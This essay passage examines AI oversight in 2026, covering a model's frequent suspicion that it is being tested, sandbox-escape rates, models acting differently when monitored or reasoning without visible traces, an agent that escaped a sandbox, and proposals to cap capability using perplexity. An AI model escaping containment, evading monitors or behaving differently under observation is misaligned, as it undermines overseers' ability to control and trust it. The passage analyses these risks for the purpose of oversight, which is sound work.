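Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. In AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The model may consider this possibility without believing it or behaving differently. But the institute also found that models sometimes change their behaviour when someone is monitoring them, according to a Chinese summary of its report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

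Suppose the 96% had also applied to Anthropic's sandbox test, so that Mythos 5.2 had no such thought in four of every hundred scenarios. If it had broken out of bounds only in those four, an overall rate of 3.1% would mean it did so in more than three-quarters of them. If the thought made no difference, the rate would have been 3.1% with or without it. The published score is consistent with both cases, which imply very different behaviour in a real hospital.

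Looking only at the scenarios without suspicion would help, but only 12 of the 300 would remain. With 95% confidence, 12 clean results could rule out only failure rates above about 22%. The model might also have suspected a test without writing it down.

Other measurements worsened. In May 2026, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a report based partly on 25 expert interviews, divided oversight into auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. The institute expected the foundations of oversight to erode unless somebody intervened. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening, some faster than they had anticipated. For instance, newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their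 reasoning, which leaves a monitor less to read.

One of the institute's experiments separates what a model tends to do from what it can do. The researchers told models to try to escape a simulated sandbox. With its safeguards off, a pre-release Mythos 5.2 refused in most runs, but when it did try, it escaped unnoticed more often than earlier models had. A developer would therefore have reported better or worse control depending on whether they measured only the refusals or only the attempts.

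By Aguirre's five requirements, Mythos 5.2 did better than its predecessor on boundaries, but comprehensibility declined across recent models. None of these tests measured whether people could change the model's goals. Improvement in one aspect is good evidence about the others only if they have a common cause, such as a change in the model's character. It is weak evidence if training corrected only the fault that testers knew how to find. The published scores don't show which happened with Mythos 5.2, but a developer could look for a common cause by testing the model in situations unlike those in training.

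A better rate can also lead people to take more risk. The fall from 39% to 3.1% is a factor of about 13, so a hospital that responded by giving its agents 13 times as many tasks would see about as many incidents as before. If it also trusted them with more important tasks, each incident could do more harm. The hospital would then have no more control over the total effect, even though each model was easier to control than the last.

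### Limits on how far AI may exceed people

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, argued in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* that keeping people in control is a reason both to continue building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Under their proposal, the limits would loosen as safety methods improved and people's abilities grew, and a laboratory would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI wants the same rules for all laboratories so that caution doesn't put any of them at a disadvantage. In September, after an agent had escaped from a sandbox, the company temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models, which it says cost it ground against competitors.

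The proposal lacks most of the details that would make it binding. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in a commentary that shares the essay's title, *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

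It does suggest a yardstick, *perplexity*, which Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had put forward the week before. Perplexity is another way to express the loss that pretraining reduces. If a model gives the correct next token a probability of 1/4 every time, its perplexity is 4, as though it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. At a probability of 1/2 it would be 2, so lower is better. In general,

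perplexity = exp(−average of log p),

where p is the probability the model gave to each token that really came next. Pachocki published the scores of 13 OpenAI models on text from the company's own code that it had kept out of training. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) welcomes this as a good candidate for one measure among several.

The data also show how quickly a limit could become urgent. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. At the new rate, laboratories would reach a limit set 0.1 below the current level in under eight months, compared with more than four years at the old rate.

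Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but raised three objections to using it as a limit. The main one is that loss measures only pretraining, and much of a model's ability now comes from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's older models GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of general capability, as reported in 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

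Kaplan also thinks laboratories could easily game the measure by changing their training in ways that worsened the loss without weakening the finished model. And a cap on pretraining would push laboratories towards reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan added in his reply that laboratories could use the waiting time to find better training methods (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*).

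These objections are versions of Goodhart's law, and they are convincing against perplexity as the only limit, but they don't show that a cap would be useless. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* studied open-weight reasoning models. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose about half as fast as it did at the frontier of open-weight reasoning models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading laboratories, a cap could at best roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, especially once laboratories had a reason to put all their effort into other kinds of training.

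Older measures, such as training compute, have similar gaps. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some at the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, so a threshold at that level would have missed them. He would add measures of a finished model's overall capability, its ability to avoid monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. He also suggests combining these measures with a waiting period before laboratories use a new model to build better ones. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

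Perplexity also doesn't depend on how many copies of a model are running. If the hospital ran 10,000 copies of the same model instead of 100, perplexity would stay the same, but the agents would write 36 billion words a day, and the monitor's false alarms would take 300 supervisors to read instead of three. Altman and Brockman come closer to addressing this problem in their essay, where they propose that the first threshold depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. For that to work as a limit, laboratories would have to agree on how many faults a monitor may miss, and measure how many it does miss on models that often suspect they are being tested.
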